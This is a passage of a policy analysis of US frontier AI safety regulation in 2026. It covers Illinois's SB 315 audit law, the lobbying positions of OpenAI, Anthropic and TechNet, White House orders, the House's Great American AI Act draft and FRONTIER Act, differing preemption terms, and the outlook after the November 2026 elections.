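WTTW News reports that the whole law takes effect in January 2028, but MultiState and the law firm Wilson Sonsini say most of it takes effect a year earlier. WTTW News also reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the state's law to cover it. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York requires none, which fits NYU Stern's account of the negotiations.

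An auditor under SB 315 must have technical expertise and no financial conflict of interest, and the fee can't depend on the result. State officials receive the findings, and the public gets a summary. But the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could keep every promise in its framework and still release something dangerous. A developer with a modest framework could therefore pass more easily than one with an ambitious one.

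OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill in the legislature, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told a state senate committee that the federal government was "well-positioned to lead" on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could lead too by "advancing aligned frameworks". After the signing, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, went further in the Daily Herald piece *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, praising the audits as "a more rigorous accountability requirement" and urging other states, and eventually Congress and the White House, to follow Illinois.

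OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state rules in March 2025, but it now publicly endorsed a binding state duty that went beyond the two earlier laws.

OpenAI had also supported a very different Illinois bill that spring, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for the most extreme harms. A critic told Fortune that it gave companies "near total protection from liability" in exchange for "a very weak requirement". OpenAI said it liked the bill's approach because that approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. But less than two months later, OpenAI wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". If the critic described SB 3444 fairly, OpenAI had changed at least its public position.

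TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, argued against the audits, telling a committee on 20 May that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights described a "fierce tech lobby" against the bill, a lobby that included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

That description doesn't show what Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI wanted, and Amazon's seat on TechNet's executive council is only weak evidence of the company's view. The bill passed with no votes against it in the House and five in the Senate, all from Republicans.

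### Reasons to leave the laws in force

Supporters of the state laws mainly argue that addressing AI risks is too urgent to wait for Congress. "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act," said Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois bill's Senate sponsor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise says that work on AI risks "cannot wait for action in Washington".

Congress had still passed no replacement for the state laws by December 2026, which supports the argument for keeping them until it acts. If the order had removed SB 53 early that year, frontier developers would have spent at least the rest of the year without the main binding disclosure rules that any American government had imposed on them.

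State laws can also show Congress what works. The House draft of June 2026 would have adopted transparency rules similar to those of California and New York. Illinois's audits could also inform Congress, since auditors, developers and state officials will have to work out what a good audit involves. From 2029, Illinois officials must also report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the law. OpenAI made this argument in June, writing that states had developed common rules that Congress "should now adopt at the national level".

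How much these laws protect anyone is less certain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed and that the ones that passed were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. That weakens both the claim that state laws heavily burden frontier developers and the claim that they have made those developers much safer, at least before the audits begin.

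Anthropic seems to agree with part of that criticism. It supported the state disclosure laws but wrote in June that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" given how fast AI was improving.

### Reasons to replace them

In the same July post that praised these laws, Lehane argued for eventually replacing them. He warned of "policy creep", in which states keep adding requirements until their laws no longer match. He said regulators would then struggle to enforce the laws, and developers would spend money on compliance that they could have spent on safety.

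The warning is reasonable, but three closely matching laws are poor evidence that it has come true. The one large difference so far is the Illinois audit requirement, which OpenAI supports. ABC News reported that states were regulating AI more by mid-June 2026, but many of their AI laws have nothing to do with frontier safety. The test of Lehane's argument will be whether a fourth or fifth state copies the existing model or adds a duty that conflicts with it. Conflicting duties are much worse for a company than one strict duty, because no single policy can satisfy both.

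He also repeated OpenAI's argument that federal experts are better placed than states to do highly technical reviews. That argument counts more against future state laws than against the present ones, since even Illinois leaves its audits to private firms.

TechNet's point about audit standards is stronger. Without a common standard, auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and companies could look for the most lenient auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that supported SB 315, both accept that there is a problem. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and OpenAI wants common standards so that one audit can serve several jurisdictions. But the audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves about a year and a half after the signing to write standards. A federal agency could write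 them without Congress overriding the Illinois law.

State laws also raise a question of legitimacy. If three states set the rules for the whole country, people in Texas and Florida live under a standard their own representatives never voted on. Pritzker answered that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" and had not done so. That is a good reason for Illinois to protect its own residents, but it doesn't fully answer people in other states who dislike the result. The objection is fairly weak for laws that mostly require disclosure, because people elsewhere can read the safety frameworks too and lose little by it. It would be much stronger if one state could stop a model's release everywhere.

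### The White House's recommendations and the June order

On 20 March 2026, the White House released the legislative recommendation that the December order had called for. The White House urged Congress to pass a law that year limiting state power over AI, and to keep federal regulation light.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer responded directly to the March recommendations. In July, Lehane reviewed federal work on frontier AI at some length. He discussed government testing, proposals from both chambers of Congress and the House draft, but not the recommendations. OpenAI also did not mention them in its June blueprint for a federal law, although it praised a different White House document there.

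That document was "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", the executive order on testing that Trump signed on 2 June. It set up a voluntary system for the government to evaluate frontier models and get early access to those with advanced cyber capabilities. Trump had pulled the order at the last minute the week before, and David Sacks had led the attempts to stop it, according to Transformer. The signing was therefore a defeat for Sacks, who had championed the December order.

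OpenAI called the June order "an important step forward" in a blueprint dated the same day, and soon confirmed that it would comply. The order resembled the arrangement OpenAI had proposed in March 2025, except that it offered no relief from state law in return.

By July OpenAI wanted more certainty about how the testing would work. Lehane wrote that the government was already testing models before it had finished the framework, and that companies needed a "consistent and repeatable approach". He criticised both an "undefined federal process" and the patchwork of state laws. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected instead that the order prepared the way for a licensing system. He called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying details of how a supposedly voluntary system would work.

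### Two House bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft offered federal rules for frontier models in exchange for preemption, the kind of deal that negotiators had reportedly failed to reach the previous December.

For three years, the draft would bar states from regulating the "development" of AI models but not their "deployment", meaning how people and businesses use them. In return, it would give CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates frontier models, a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year. CAISI would license independent auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one. These auditors would have a broader job than those in Illinois, because they would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate,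 not just whether it had followed them.

The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. For example, a rule that a chatbot must not encourage a child to self-harm is about how people use the product, but a company may have to change how it trains the model to comply. Transformer reported that critics thought the draft could block some child-safety laws without adequately replacing them at the federal level. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that, as written, its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

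Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the draft bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the elections, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies. That made its support hard to win for any bill of this kind, because Trahan's side was accepting preemption in exchange for strict requirements.

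OpenAI was more encouraging. Lehane called the work "a productive step forward" with many provisions "worthy of support", and added that no draft with a realistic chance of passing would be perfect. He didn't say which provisions he meant or whether he accepted the three-year ban.

Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), described it as a national, risk-based framework that grew out of the larger draft. According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The word "new" may mean existing state laws would survive, which would be a large concession to California, New York and Illinois.

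The bill would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

It is unclear how the developers responded to the FRONTIER Act. Lehane praised the earlier draft eight days before the bill was introduced, so his praise can't count as support for the bill itself. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

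### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

Both companies published their terms in June 2026, eight days apart. Both want Congress to require risk assessments, published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular outside scrutiny. They also agree that preemption should come with a strong federal law, not before it. They disagree on how broad preemption should be and whether the government should be able to stop a release.

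| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law needed before preemption | A comprehensive framework built on the three state laws | A "rigorous" law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal |
| State laws to remove | Those that regulate the same frontier safety risks | Only those covering functions that Congress has expressly taken over |
| State laws to keep | Youth protection, energy, environment and AI education, among others | Everything else, including claims for damages |
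| Power to stop a release | None for CAISI, which would evaluate and advise | Some way to "block or deter" unsafe models |

OpenAI would have federal law preempt state laws that address the same risks, while Anthropic would have it preempt state laws that serve a function the federal government has taken over. Suppose Congress passed a law that required testing models for biological and cyber risks but left out audits. OpenAI's wording would remove Illinois's audit requirement because it addresses the same risks, while Anthropic's would keep it because Congress had not taken over auditing. Neither company would consider such a limited federal law acceptable, but negotiators tend to remove requirements as a bill moves towards a vote, and each removal would make the difference in wording more important.

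Anthropic also tried to limit courts' ability to expand preemption. It wanted judges not to infer preemption from the general purpose of a federal law, and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. It said that compliance with the federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law. OpenAI rejected blanket protection from liability too, but its blueprint doesn't say whether people could still bring claims under state law.

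Anthropic's terms are more lenient than some state laws on incident reporting. It proposed giving developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. It also listed "closely related reporting obligations" among the state rules that a federal law could displace. A federal law could therefore meet Anthropic's terms and still replace a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one. OpenAI's blueprint sets no reporting deadline.

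The two companies are furthest apart on releases. OpenAI would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, but would leave the final decision to the developer. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. That protects developers from delays at an understaffed agency, but it would also let Congress weaken the system by underfunding it. Anthropic set out several options, from fines to bans on releasing further models, and suggested limits such as requiring the agency to go to court. It presented these as possibilities and acknowledged "much room for debate".

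The Great American AI Act draft probably fails Anthropic's test, because it would ban state regulation of model development, which covers much more than specific safety functions. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to passing. Its summary describes preemption that matches the "governance functions" the law occupies, which is very close to Anthropic's own wording, but its ban on new state duties covers a category of risk, as OpenAI preferred. The power to restrict a model goes further than OpenAI's blueprint and is within the range Anthropic was willing to discuss.

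In December 2025 the administration and the developers seemed to share a goal, since both wanted preemption. Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that had published detailed terms, wanted a stricter federal law than the White House had requested from Congress, including duties it had been resisting.

### After the November 2026 elections

Congress did nothing on preemption before the midterm elections. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027.

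*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicted that a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027 and include government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Hashim also expected AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting the new Congress. The law he expected would be closer to Anthropic's terms than to OpenAI's, since OpenAI doesn't want CAISI to approve or block releases.

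Hashim's forecast depends heavily on Trump. Writing the morning after the vote, he thought Democrats might win 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. On those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, which is difficult but possible. To override a veto, they would need eleven, along with 29 Republicans in the House. Hashim thought the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion for the Cato Institute, arguing that Congress should write a light-touch bill because it has to survive a veto.

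Trahan argued on 1 December, in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so she and Obernolte would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have less reason to offer the same terms, because California's law is in force and New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect on 1 January. They can hold out for a stronger federal law while the largest developers follow the state laws.
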